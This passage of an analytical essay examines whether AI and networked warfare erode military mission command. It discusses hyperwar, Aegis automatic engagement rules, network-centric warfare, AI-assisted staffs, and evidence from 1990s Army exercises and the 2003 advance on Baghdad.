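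Payne accepts a human check where there is time for one, since losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. Against an enemy whose own machines respond at once, he thinks pausing for guidance is poor strategy, and he doesn't expect any ban to hold. He concludes, more narrowly than the title suggests, that mission command is stretched "to its limit", because the commander's intent may not cover every case and the commander can't step in. This holds even if machines turn out to follow intent well, which is a separate question.

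### Hyperwar

The idea became popularly known as "hyperwar" in 2017, when John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, published "On Hyperwar" in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They defined it, as quoted by the American Security Project, as a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. Their vignettes, as summarised in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), describe autonomous swarms that choose and strike targets on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on networks.

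A later article, Husain's *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, gives the clearest account of how this would work. Husain divides the battlefield into a grid of small cells and short time slots, and compares the strength of the two sides in each cell. Software could redo thousands of these comparisons as units move and look for the smallest set of movements that gives its own side local superiority. A small force of drones could then outnumber a much larger army at each point that matters. Husain writes that no human commander could process the comparisons, let alone act on them in time.

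No human commander has to handle a thousand local situations, because an army has a thousand lieutenants to do it. The case for removing the lieutenants also assumes that software coordinates the cells better than people who share an intent. That may well be true, but Husain's evidence for it is thin. He cites a 2020 contest in which an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, which is a real case of speed. Most of his other examples are drones over Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, and they don't show decisions too fast for people. He stresses how cheap the drones are and how long they stay airborne, and reports a theory that pilots in Turkey flew some of those over Azerbaijan.

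### What an Aegis crew decides beforehand

Ships under missile attack are a better and much older example. Aegis, the radar and missile system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, was first deployed operationally in the early 1980s. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups it with the Navy's Phalanx gun and the Army's Patriot missile. Under set conditions, all three can select and engage targets without a human firing each shot.

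In the same years the Navy was adopting its own form of mission command, called command by negation. The officer commanding a group of ships delegates parts of its defence, such as air defence, to subordinates. A subordinate who sees a need to act reports what he or she intends to do "unless otherwise directed", then does it without waiting for a reply. Silence counts as consent, but the superior can veto the action. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* links the practice to missile defence, where a ship may have "an engagement window of mere seconds".

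Aegis extends the arrangement one level further down, with the machine in the subordinate's place. The crew enters rules that the Navy calls doctrine, though they have little in common with the doctrine in an army manual. A US military specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes people inserting them by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". To use invented numbers, a rule might cover any track within 20 miles that flies below 500 feet at more than 500 knots, heads for the ship and does not answer a friend-or-foe signal. The crew also decides whether a track that fits the rule triggers an alert, a prepared shot that waits for approval, or a launch.

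For most purposes a person still acts at each engagement. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains its ships, describes operators selecting the weapon. In the fully automatic setting, the system matches the track to the rule, assigns a missile and fires. *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, an online catalogue entry, calls this setting Auto Special and describes it as reserved for attacks that leave no time for human decisions. People can still switch the setting off, change the rules or order the system to hold fire on one track. The entry wrongly treats the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed 290 people, as a case of autonomous misidentification. An Aegis cruiser shot down the airliner on its captain's order.

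Whether a crew has time to judge a threat depends on how fast the missiles fly and how many arrive together. The blog post *Speed of the Kill Chain* (2026) calculates that a missile flying at Mach 0.85 and detected 20 nautical miles away takes about 130 seconds to arrive, though it calls that range optimistic for a missile skimming the waves. Even so, an officer who needs ten seconds to judge a threat has plenty of time. At Mach 3 the missile covers the distance in 36 seconds. If the interceptor needs 18 of them, as in the timing model, the officer can judge one missile but not two in a row. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, the radar can track more than 100 targets at once, so a large salvo can also leave too little time for human judgment. The officer could approve firing on the salvo as a group, but that is hardly different from writing a rule.

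The captain's veto also weakens as the time to use it shrinks. Silence means consent only if the captain had time to object, and a captain who learns of a launch after it has happened has consented, at most, to the rule that allowed it.

The software has none of the freedom that mission command gives a subordinate, so the captain has not delegated to it in that sense. It carries out a set reaction to a set condition and has no purpose to guide it if the reaction stops making sense. McClure would have called this command by plan. A script doesn't adjust when the enemy does something its author never imagined, which is the weakness he saw in Frederick's method. Judgement stays with the captain, to whom the fleet commander still delegates. The Navy has run both systems for some forty years, so automating the last seconds did not end mission command in the ranks above.

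### Predict and act

Sam White, deputy director of a strategy centre at the U.S. Army War College, thinks the Aegis pattern is spreading to the rest of war. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) describes three stages. Software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fuses its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. It then anticipates what the enemy may do next. At the highest speeds the separate decision also disappears, and the loop becomes "predict-act", in which the software makes a forecast, attaches a confidence score and acts once the score passes a threshold. White writes that the person "sets in advance the conditions under which the machine will act".

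White uses "predict" for two very different things. Aegis predicts where a missile already in flight will be a few seconds from now, which is a matter of geometry. The other kind of prediction is forecasting that an adversary is about to move, so as to move first. His examples of fully automatic action are Aegis, Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the last stretch of flight when jammed, and all of them predict only the path of a target. The dangers he warns of come mostly from forecasting intentions. He compares them to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes, and imagines two nuclear-armed states whose systems set each other off in the same way.

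A reader, Bill Ault, objected in a comment on the article that Boyd's orientation means continuously remaking one's picture of the world, and that a fused display only improves observation. A Dutch article in Militaire Spectator raises a different objection, that human brains already predict first, act on the prediction, and then look for signs of error. If so, prediction itself is fairly harmless, and the danger comes when nothing checks the prediction before the next shot.

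Several of White's remedies are meant to restore that check. Special teams would try to fool their own side's software, and staffs would sometimes have to reconstruct a machine's plan by hand. Commanders would demand near-certainty before a machine acts in a murky crisis and accept less when defending against a fast attack. White calls such limits the most critical part of a future commander's intent. But they only set when a machine may act and don't explain the purpose of the action, as intent is supposed to.

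### Lacey's last order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes the argument furthest in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects AI to control the decisive opening battles of wars after 2030, and he expects any force that keeps people in or even on the loop to lose. He writes that the side that slows down for a human veto "will see its military forces shattered" during the pause.

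His war begins with software attacking and defending networks and satellites. Thousands of swarms follow, each with thousands of drones. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones at the first, a software agent reassigns some of the other 9,000. If the whole swarm is destroyed, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere, and an agent above that one may abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait. Some agents travel with the swarms in case communications fail. Every agent acts within its authority and the commander's intent, and a higher agent can override it.

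This closely follows mission command, except that software fills every post below the people who write the intent. Lacey calls that intent the "first and last order" and expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages. The U.S. Army wants a brief paragraph, which works because the reader has years of training and a shared sense of what is unacceptable. Lacey's machines have neither, so he would have officers write in the moral limits too. A document that long looks much like the detailed plan that Moltke was trying to abolish.

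Some of the decisions in the scenario are also slower than the description implies. Attacks on networks may well be too fast for people, but a propeller drone flying at 100 miles an hour needs about 50 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest, and a decision to give up a campaign there doesn't have to be made in microseconds. Lacey cites more than 13,000 AI-assisted strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes across the whole force, a load that several officers could share. Large numbers of drones don't by themselves rule out human control either. He mentions a US test in which one person controlled 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and at that ratio a million drones would need about 9,000 controllers.

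Lacey would answer that the battle changes radically every second, so the controllers' picture is out of date before they finish looking at it. That is plausible if both sides field swarms as large as those he describes. He argues that the decision to start a war must remain human, although defences must be ready to respond without permission. He also concedes that the losing side may refuse to give up, that both sides may run out of drones and missiles, and that AI may fail in situations outside its training. Soldiers would then have to take and hold the ground.

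### Operations that leave people time

Missile defence fits the argument best because the attacker determines how long the defender has to respond, and a defender who responds too late is hit. Drone swarms fit it partly, because a jammed drone must steer itself through the final seconds, but someone may have had an hour to choose its target.

The usual example from cyber operations gives only partial support to the view that machine speed leaves no human to delegate to. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes a hypothetical adversary whose AI finds a software flaw and turns it into a weapon in minutes, while the defender's fix waits for a human reviewer. Minutes are enough for an engineer at the keyboard who has permission to install the fix. The delay comes from sending the question to somebody else, so the first remedy is to delegate the decision to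 the engineer. That stops working when hundreds of flaws arrive together, and the defender then needs rules like those of an Aegis crew.

This view hardly applies to moving a brigade. If 1,000 vehicles share one road, 50 metres apart, the column is 50 kilometres long, and at 25 kilometres an hour the last vehicle sets off two hours after the first. Software that picks the route in a second doesn't shorten that delay, so battalion commanders have time to point out that a bridge won't carry their tanks, and the brigade commander has time to change the plan. The same column may need automatic guns against drones, so its commander would have to deal with both machine speed and human speed in one afternoon.

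In *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (Pritchard, 2019), US Army Major Michael Pritchard describes such a commander's control as "grip". He accepts that AI may make the decision cycle too short for humans to keep up with, and concludes that mission command needs extending. The commander tightens or loosens this grip along two scales, one for how much the machine may do without approval and the other for how far machines take over roles that people now fill. The captain of an Aegis ship who switches between settings already does this along the first scale.

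Outside missile defence, a force often has some choice about its own pace, and the fastest pace isn't obviously best. Lieutenant General Hinote of the US Air Force told a National Academies workshop that giving up some speed to gain feedback may be worthwhile, and that speed may not be the best way to defeat China. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* criticizes four war games about future conflict, which its author attended, for assuming the value of speed when they should have tested it.

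## The view that faster war makes delegation more necessary

Some officers and scholars reject both pessimistic forecasts, at least for the large part of war in which people on the spot still have time to decide. They agree that technology speeds up events, but they argue that if headquarters can't keep up and a captain still can, an army has more reason to delegate than before.

In the timing model, this happens when the window for action shrinks faster than the time headquarters needs to respond. Suppose digital links and a quicker staff let the corps commander answer in 30 minutes instead of the 150 it took with riders, while the enemy, with its own links and drones, closes the gap in its line after 15 minutes instead of 60. The brigade commander has a live map and can decide in 5 minutes instead of 10. Headquarters is now five times faster, but its order still arrives 15 minutes after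 the gap closes. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible because people spend most of the 30 minutes reading, discussing and approving, and better radios don't shorten that work.

Supporters of this view can also answer Bateman, whose company commander lost out to the battalion because the screen in the tank turret was only 12 inches. A captain with a picture as good as the battalion's would also see the ground firsthand.

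### Network-centric warfare

The best-known American version came from the Navy. In testimony to Congress, *Statement of Vice Admiral A. K. Cebrowski* (1997), Arthur Cebrowski described a shift from "platform-centric" war, in which each ship or aircraft fights mainly with what its own crew can see, to "network-centric" war, in which they share what they see. He valued the shift for the "speed of command" it would bring. A conventional force pauses between attacks while its commanders collect reports and decide, which lets the enemy recover. Cebrowski thought a networked force could plan and act at the same time. He told the committee that speed of command "flattens the hierarchy".

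His example was the Navy's response to the Taiwan Strait crisis of the previous year. Staffs used e-mail, video conferences and shared graphics in place of formal text messages. Commanders on the scene understood the mission and the intent better, asked fewer questions, and kept planning during the operation. But this was an easy test, because nobody was jamming the ships' links. An admiral can also use a video conference to give detailed instructions as easily as to explain intent.

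Cebrowski also presented an analysis of missiles that home in on enemy radars. In that analysis, linking the missiles with the other services' weapons destroyed the most targets and did so early, when losses most affect a campaign. This is a good argument for connecting weapons, but it isn't evidence about who should decide when to fire them.

In *Network Centric Warfare*, an article for the magazine Proceedings, Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) drew on complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, to argue that complex military operations organise best from the bottom up. They called this self-synchronisation. Hutchins, Kleinman and colleagues (2001), who designed an experiment to study it, describe it in *Enablers of Self-Synchronization for Network-Centric Operations* as the ability of a well-informed force to organise and synchronise complex operations by itself.

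Under ordinary mission command, a battalion commander sets the boundaries between companies and the timing of their movements. Self-synchronisation leaves part of that coordination to the companies. Suppose A and B companies are advancing side by side and a destroyed bridge stops B. Normally B reports this, battalion headquarters works out what it means, and an order reaches A some minutes later. In a self-synchronising battalion, A's commander sees on the map that B has halted and that enemy tanks are heading for it. Knowing that the battalion's task is to protect the road behind B, the commander sends a platoon to block the tanks and tells everyone else.

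If C company, on B's other side, does the same at the same moment, the battalion has two platoons in one place and a gap somewhere else. Leonhard feared this kind of uncoordinated initiative. The network reduces the risk as long as A and C can see each other's moves before they commit.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, has summarised the theory as the Defense Department presented it to Congress in 2001. In that account, networking improves information sharing, which improves everyone's picture of the situation. The shared picture enables self-synchronisation and faster command, which greatly increase effectiveness.

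The doubtful step in this argument is the assumption that a shared picture leads to shared action. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that teams can look at the same data and reach incompatible conclusions because they start from different assumptions, authorities and incentives. He thinks AI can widen such disagreements by speeding up analysis before anyone has agreed on what the problem is. A's commander knew what the road was for, which the map didn't show, and so turned the right way.

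Nothing in the chain stops a general from intervening, either. Brigade and division see B's symbol stop at the same moment as A does, and either could give the order. The 1999 book in which Garstka, David Alberts and Frederick Stein defined network-centric warfare promised less than the slogans did. In its definition, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*, the network yields "a degree of self-synchronization".

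### Power to the Edge

Many officers in the United States and allied countries worried that self-synchronisation meant losing control. In *Power to the Edge*, Alberts and Hayes (2003) answer that it depends on four conditions. Everyone must understand the commander's intent in the same way. The force must have good information and a shared awareness of the situation. People at every level must be competent, and they must trust the information, the equipment and one another. Alberts and Hayes don't assume that a force should try to self-synchronise where these conditions don't hold.

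Networks supply information and can help spread intent, but competence and trust have to come from elsewhere. The Pentagon's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* (2005) argues that networking "takes full advantage of the trust we place in our junior and noncommissioned officers", which presupposes that the trust already exists.

The same difficulty appears in Alberts and Hayes's main historical case, the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. The French and Spanish ships were heavier and carried more guns, but the British had better sailors and faster gunners. Nelson sailed straight at the enemy line to break it, which exposed the lightly armed bows of his ships to full broadsides on the way in. He had explained this plan to his captains in a series of meetings as the fleet crossed the Atlantic and returned. Once the fighting began, they could hardly communicate. Even so, several times when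 a British ship was fighting a larger enemy, another British ship attacked from the opposite side, forcing the enemy to divide its few trained gunners. The British lost no ships, and their opponents lost about 20.

In this battle, the captains coordinated without orders or a network. They could see the fighting from their own decks, and they had spent weeks learning how their admiral thought. The case supports what Alberts and Hayes say about intent, competence and trust, but it can't show that electronic links would produce the same behaviour in a force that lacks those three.

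Their survey of older command styles supports the same conclusion. In Cold War NATO, British orders were about a third as long as American orders from equivalent headquarters, because British officers set fewer milestones and constraints. Research on the Second World War suggested to them that American plans became less detailed as units gained experience. If that is right, armies loosen control when they come to trust their officers' competence. The Israelis studied the same history and judged the German style the most successful, but they kept the power to intervene because they feared losing control of key engagements.

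Alberts and Hayes also accept much of the pessimists' case. They write that command could be almost completely centralised with a good network, most likely by letting senior officers intervene as they see fit. They recommend orders from the centre when one misstep in a crisis could start a war, and when troops lack the skill to act independently. On their account, technology no longer determines how centralised command is, and commanders can choose. Simonetti and Tripodi saw the same freedom of choice in Iraq in 2003, and it worried them.

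### Storr on overload

Jim Storr, a British infantry officer who wrote high-level doctrine, thought the network would favour delegation. In his chapter of *The Big Issue* (2003), a collection by officers at the British Army's doctrine centre, he observes that the information passing among a group of people grows roughly with the square of their number, while their capacity to deal with it grows only in proportion. Ten officers make 45 pairs and forty make 780, so four times as many people have about 17 times as many possible conversations. A headquarters that grows to absorb more reports therefore falls further behind. Storr concludes that the people closest to the source of the complexity should decide, guided by the commander's intent so that their decisions suit the wider plan.

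He calls this explanation "somewhat simplistic", and I agree, because armies arrange staffs in branches so that forty people don't all have to talk to one another. It is also a better argument against large staffs than against powerful generals, since a general with a small staff and good software could still decide everything.

Storr's point about attention is stronger. He calls the urge to steer distant soldiers from a capital city the "long handled screwdriver". A government minister may be able to speak directly to a section commander, who leads about eight soldiers, but only to one at a time, and all the others are working 24 hours a day. In peacekeeping, with one roadblock or one shooting to attend to, the minister has time to interfere. When the fighting intensifies, there is too much to interfere with. On this view, faster war protects most captains by overloading the people who would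 like to take over, though those people may still call a captain who is at the critical point or on the evening news.

Storr saw other threats to mission command unrelated to speed. Some British commanders talked about it but allowed their subordinates little freedom. An officer who fears ending up in court will plan in great detail and ask for precise instructions, however good the radios are. Delegation also needs training, and Storr suggests that the British scripted the Battle of the Somme so closely partly because many divisions were too raw for anything else.

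Storr regarded self-synchronisation as mission command taken further, and pointed out that German doctrine in the 1930s already expected infantry and artillery to coordinate without direction from above. His civilian example is the British fuel protests of 2000, in which scattered groups caused havoc without national leadership. They shared the aim of moving the government on fuel tax, and followed events through the news, telephones and the internet. The protests show that a network can coordinate people, but stopping fuel deliveries is much easier than timing artillery to land just ahead of one's own infantry, so the example does not show that a network can coordinate a battle. Storr nevertheless expected a "renaissance of Mission Command".

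### Centralisation as a dial

Software now interprets information as well as carrying it, so writers on AI have had to adapt the argument. Patrick Hofstetter of the Swiss Military Academy, with Marius Geller and Florian Gerster, wrote *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the 2025 article that objects to NATO's word "execution". They argue that commanders should keep adjusting how centralised command is, and place every command arrangement on three scales.

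One scale runs from fully centralised to fully decentralised, another from strategic to tactical command, and a third covers the kind of AI in use. Large language models running in distant data centres suit senior headquarters, which have to merge intelligence and plan campaigns. Small models running on the device, known as edge AI, suit platoons because they work without a link to the rear. Between these is software that runs across several units and revises its estimates as evidence arrives.

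A special operations team deep in enemy territory would be at the tactical, decentralised end of the range and use edge AI, while the opening of a large joint campaign would be near the opposite end. A force may also start an operation under tight control, give subordinates more freedom as the action becomes complicated, and tighten control briefly to coordinate a decisive attack. In decentralised settings, AI speeds up observing and orienting, and the leader on the spot decides and acts within the commander's intent.

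The scheme describes different levels of delegation but gives no rule for choosing among them. The superior will normally choose, while continuing to receive information from below and being trusted to step in only when necessary. The paper predicts that a seemingly complete picture of the battlefield will tempt senior leaders to micromanage, and it relies on a culture of trust to restrain them. But making the level of delegation easy to change may itself erode that trust, since a captain who could soon lose the freedom to act has a reason to check with superiors first.

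One problem with edge AI is that a central office can change what every platoon does without giving an order, because the platoon owns the device but somebody else usually trains the software and sends the updates. Suppose a model hides any vehicle that it rates less than 80 percent likely to be military, and a central office raises the threshold to 90 after a bad strike elsewhere. Every platoon leader then sees fewer targets, though each still decides alone.

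Armies have always shaped officers' decisions from the centre through schools and manuals, and this common training is a large part of what makes initiative safe. But a captain who can tell when a manual doesn't fit the situation still can't notice a vehicle that never appears on the screen.

### Intent for people and machines

One remedy is to let units change the software themselves. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, want soldiers to be able to have algorithms reprogrammed when the enemy changes tactics, at the front as well as in safe rear areas. Benjamin Jensen teaches at the Marine Corps University, and Jake Kwon is a major general on the Army staff.

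Their main proposal is to extend mission command to teams of people and machines. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose squads include armed ground robots. The company commander studies live data from drones and satellites, picks the ground that will secure the flank, and assigns it to a platoon. Algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy and which targets matter most, and the platoon leaders refine these suggestions and issue quick orders. In its fullest form, the proposal would also let a soldier give intent directly to a swarm of drones by stating the objective, the wider purpose, and any limits and preferences. The software would then estimate whether the means fit the aim and how likely the mission is to succeed.

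To give machines something like the shared background that officers have, Jensen and Kwon want a "living inventory" of reference cases drawn from exercises, wargames and records of how leaders decided. Whoever selects the cases would teach the machines what a good decision looks like, so the inventory could extend central control, as the updates do. But if units reprogram their own machines freely, the machines gradually lose their common reference points. Recording decisions also creates a file on each lieutenant's judgement, and a lieutenant who knows that may choose the textbook answer.

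Jensen and Kwon describe mission-type orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution", which Hofstetter and his co-authors specifically call a misreading. If the software picks the engagement area and the platoon leaders of 2028 only occupy it, nobody has delegated the choice of method to them.

### Condensing reports and distilling guidance

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, start from information overload, as Storr did, but propose software as the solution. Sorin Adam Matei is a communication scholar at Purdue University, and Kyle Reed is a US Army intelligence warrant officer. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and makes them worse after that. They therefore argue that mission command works best when information is deliberately unequal, with abundant detail going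 up the chain of command and short guidance coming down.

AI would first condense the detail. It turns video, reports and messages into structured records, labelling vehicles and roads in images and storing the connections between people, places and events. It then reduces the records to answers to the few questions the commander has marked as critical, or to a ranked list of options. Instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander reads that the main supply route is compromised and that the software recommends another within four hours. In the paper's fictional opening scene, a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut receives a single alert about an armoured column three kilometres away and requests a strike, while analysts further back study the whole battle.

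This would help an overloaded captain, but it recreates the imbalance that alarmed Bateman. Higher headquarters would have access to everything, while tactical teams would see "only the information that enables rapid initiative within intent". John Stenbit, the Pentagon official who wrote the foreword to *Power to the Edge*, wanted nearly the reverse, a network from which people at every level pull whatever they judge useful, so that the sender needn't guess what will matter to them. Disciplined initiative depends on noticing when the situation has changed enough to justify departing from orders, and a captain with one alert can act on it fast but may miss such a change. Allowing the captain to call up the rest of the picture would help, though it would take some time.

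Matei and Reed also recognise that such transparency can tempt leaders "to hover over every tactical decision", and they trust careful integration to prevent this. The measurements they propose wouldn't show whether it had. They would track how much data arrives per minute, how long the software takes to fuse it, how quickly a detection leads to action, and how far commanders trust the output. They cite a student simulation at West Point in which AI aids cut the time from sensing a target to shooting at it from 11 minutes to 7.7. A headquarters could improve on all four measures while taking every decision itself. The trust measure may also mislead, because it counts how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, and a captain who accepted all of them without checking would score perfectly.

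### Smaller staffs

Jensen, writing alone, criticizes the headquarters itself in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025). He argues that modern staffs still resemble Napoleon's but have grown with each new kind of warfare, until the extra people hinder more than they help. Large command posts are also easy to find. An image of a US brigade's electronic emissions, taken during training in California, shows its command posts as bright red patches. Jensen wants small teams to draft plans, combine intelligence and play the enemy with the help of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

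His team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared designs for such a staff in three scenarios: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and an island invasion. In the design that did best, people and AI agents continually revised the plan. The study compared ways of organising an AI-assisted staff, so it is weak evidence on how few people a headquarters can manage with. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning for several years, but that its effect on human judgement remains unexplored.

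Small headquarters favour delegation because they have fewer people to supervise with, but only if software doesn't take over the supervising. Jensen expects agents to let a team run several planning groups at once, and similar agents could follow 30 platoons and alert the general whenever one strayed from the plan. Storr's minister could bother only one section commander at a time and had to know which one to call, which limited how much he could interfere. An agent that identifies the right commander removes much of that protection.

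Storr, in *The Changing Character of Command*, reaches small staffs by another route. He recommends that individuals do the planning, that orders after the first be brief, and that commanders delegate. Smaller headquarters would follow naturally. A staff that shrinks because it writes less leaves its subordinates more room to decide for themselves. If it shrinks because software drafts the annexes, its orders can stay as long as they were. They may well get longer because they take less work to write; Moltke had to forbid long orders even when officers wrote them by hand.

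## Whether senior commanders take over because they can see the front

Moltke's officers wrote overlong orders with pen and ink, so commanders can control subordinates too closely without any network. Some writers conclude that technology is a minor cause, and that armies fail at mission command because of how they promote officers, train them and treat mistakes. They argue that better screens only expose the failure. Since Bateman made his forecast in 1996, exercises and the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine have supplied evidence on this dispute, but few of the people who collected it set out to measure who was giving the orders.

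### The cultural explanation

Donald Vandergriff, a retired US Army officer, argues for this view in his Strategy Bridge article *The Myth of Mission Command*. He says that the Army moves officers on before they master a job and breaks up units before their members know one another. Under an unforgiving personnel system, officers learn to wait for orders, follow procedure and keep bad news from their superiors. The generals who rise through it have little experience of working with people they trust. On this account, such generals would take over from their subordinates anyway, and a live video feed only gives them another way to do it.

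Vandergriff blames training too. He complains that the Army's combat training centres, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force, teach techniques that soldiers repeat whatever the conditions. He would replace the thick manuals with booklets of about 30 double-spaced pages and run exercises that end with clear winners and losers. The historian Jörg Muth has also traced differences between American and German command to the schools that officers attended before the Second World War.

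Better equipment hasn't always made headquarters faster. Vandergriff points to the air tasking order, the schedule that assigns missions to aircraft. Staffs took 24 hours to produce one in the Vietnam War, and 72 to 96 hours in the 1991 Gulf War and over Kosovo in 1999. He argues that a company naturally works faster than a corps, and a plan that synchronises everybody forces them to work at the same pace. The corps can't speed up because its staff has too much data to sort, so the company slows down. The comparison ignores differences in the size of the campaigns and the number of allies, but it is a useful warning that headquarters can slow down even as computers improve.

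Ryan Orsini, a serving officer who wrote *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* for The Strategy Bridge, takes a more mixed view. He builds on the scholar Eitan Shamir, who argued that an army importing mission command changes it twice, once when it chooses which parts to adopt and again when old habits pull its practice away from its manuals. Orsini adds that soldiers lose trust in the idea if they hear the chief of staff condemn micromanagement but still receive detailed tasks. In one of his examples, the Army centralised its training when budgets fell in the 1990s and again in the 2010s, relying on digital simulations and compulsory schedules. That change had nothing to do with commanders being able to see the battlefield.

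A commentary by Nextgov (2017) argues the opposite, that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralised control, in business as well as in war, and mentions Prussian generals who complained about constant telegrams. "Every" is too strong if the German divisions of 1940 really used their radios mainly to hear reports. But if the pattern holds across armies with very different habits, culture can't be the main cause of centralisation.

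If generals take over because they can see the front, they should do so more often as their view improves, even in armies whose officers trust one another. If the cause is instead an army's culture, commanders who distrust their subordinates will issue detailed orders even when they can't see the front, and those who trust them will not interfere even when they can watch a platoon on a screen.

### The digital brigade of 1997

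Bateman proposed testing his forecast at the National Training Center by giving one battalion commander a full view of an exercise. The Army had already taken digital battalions there in 1993 and 1994. Troutman analysed the results in *Information Systems and the Heavy Force*, a 1996 monograph written at an Army staff school. In the 1994 exercise, every commander down to platoon leader had a digitally linked vehicle. The battalion still failed to beat the opposing force consistently, and its loss ratio was no better than that of ordinary battalions and sometimes worse. Troutman found that digital units were better at destroying vehicles with direct fire and at combining different weapons, but concluded that they lost because they lacked basic tactical skill. This suggests that people's skill matters more than equipment in deciding who wins, but he didn't study who made the decisions.

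In March 1997 the Army brought a whole digital brigade to the centre. *Task Force XXI* (Hanna, 1997) describes a force of about 5,000 soldiers and more than 900 modified vehicles. Each vehicle had a computer and a GPS receiver that automatically reported its position to the rest of the brigade. The computers also showed enemy positions supplied by drones, radar aircraft and scouts.

The Army hypothesized that these links would increase the brigade's killing power, chances of survival and speed. According to Strayer (1999), in *The Use of Advanced Warfighting Experiments to Support Acquisition Decisions*, instruments recorded movements and simulated casualties, and audio equipment recorded the radio traffic. An analyst could have used the recordings to count how often a battalion commander gave an order directly to a platoon, which is what Bateman wanted to know. But the Army's five published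 objectives for the exercise concerned equipment, tactics, supply and what to buy.

The results were poor on the Army's own questions. The Associated Press (1997) reported that an internal review by the Pentagon's test office found no gain in any of the three qualities and "rampant" computer malfunctions. The exercise produced 32 simulated deaths from friendly fire, more than three times the average per exercise in the previous three, which had 28 in total. The brigade's screens were supposed to show where every friendly vehicle was.

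A spokesman for the division replied that this was an experiment, which nobody could pass or fail. Strayer gives better reasons for caution. The Army tested dozens of new devices at once, so no one could separate their effects. The centre also makes its opposing force so strong that a visiting brigade seldom wins. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that had studied the centre for years, thought statistically meaningful results would take at least twelve exercises, and this was only one.

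Hanna found the network "far more useful to higher commanders than to soldiers and leaders" in contact with the enemy, because people in a fight have little time to look at a computer. They relied on voice radio, which also let a commander hear how urgent a report was. This supports Bateman's premise that digital equipment gives the rear a better picture than the front. Hanna left open whether a shared picture would help subordinates seize opportunities or let superiors crush their initiative. He also worried that leaders used to a perfect picture would hesitate without one.

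The exercise's organisers did not allow the opposing force to jam or hack the network, so the brigade never faced the condition most likely to push decisions back down to captains.

The Army's next networked force was the Stryker brigade, named after its wheeled armoured vehicle. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation commissioned RAND to write a case study of such a brigade's certification exercise. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the first of these brigades could perform as designed, but not consistently. Its weaknesses included staff planning, using digital systems and carrying out company-level missions. The corps commander responsible for it blamed a rushed schedule and too little training time. Once the brigade was in Iraq, Army analysts complained of slow and overheating command systems, according to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005).

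These reports complicate both explanations. Bateman assumed that the equipment works, and a brigade commander whose display has overheated cannot use it to steer a platoon. But a commander whose companies are weak at their own missions has a good reason to step in, even in an army with a healthy culture.

### The advance on Baghdad

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a better test of what commanders do with a network because lives depended on the outcome. Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues examined the Army's V Corps and its leading division, the 3rd Infantry, in *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*. They invited 1,875 officers who had served in the campaign to complete an online survey, and 539 (29 percent) did. They also held more than 50 interviews, averaging two hours each.

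The conditions were close to those Bateman had described. Satellite links gave division and corps commanders a live map they could consult from a moving vehicle. Companies received a tracking system that showed friendly vehicles, but because of a "connectivity gap" below brigade, much of the other information never reached the lowest levels. The headquarters therefore had a better picture than the companies did, and on Bateman's reasoning they would be expected to start directing them.

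Cammons and colleagues report that senior commanders who could see the front apparently did not take over. Brigades and the units below them fought the current battle, while the division planned 24 to 48 hours ahead and the corps up to 96 hours ahead, so each headquarters had its own work. The researchers took this as a sign that senior leaders were confident and trusted their subordinates, and they credited training and rehearsals before the war with building that trust. They also found that the network had not flattened the hierarchy, although some advocates of network-centric warfare had expected it to.

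The evidence for this finding is thin. The researchers call the absence of micromanagement "an interesting note" and give no figures for it. They collected the survey answers about a year and a half after the campaign. Senior officers who micromanaged are also unlikely to say so in an interview. One of the study's three reviewers was the general who had commanded V Corps. The office that paid for the study had made network-centric warfare the guiding idea of its reforms.

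Other explanations don't involve trust. Commanders had a poorer picture of the enemy than they had expected, and units still had to find Iraqi forces by running into them. The division commander had to follow four brigade battles at once, each against a different enemy. The Iraqi forces were, in the researchers' words, "largely inept and ineffective", so superiors seldom saw anything alarming enough to make them intervene.

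The division's commander, Major General Blount, told Vandergriff in 2005 that the division had stayed 24 hours ahead of what the corps and theatre headquarters knew, and of their orders. Blount had an obvious interest in remembering the campaign that way. But if he was right, his superiors could see his vehicles' symbols on a map without understanding what the division was doing, so their restraint is even weaker evidence of what they would have done with a good view.

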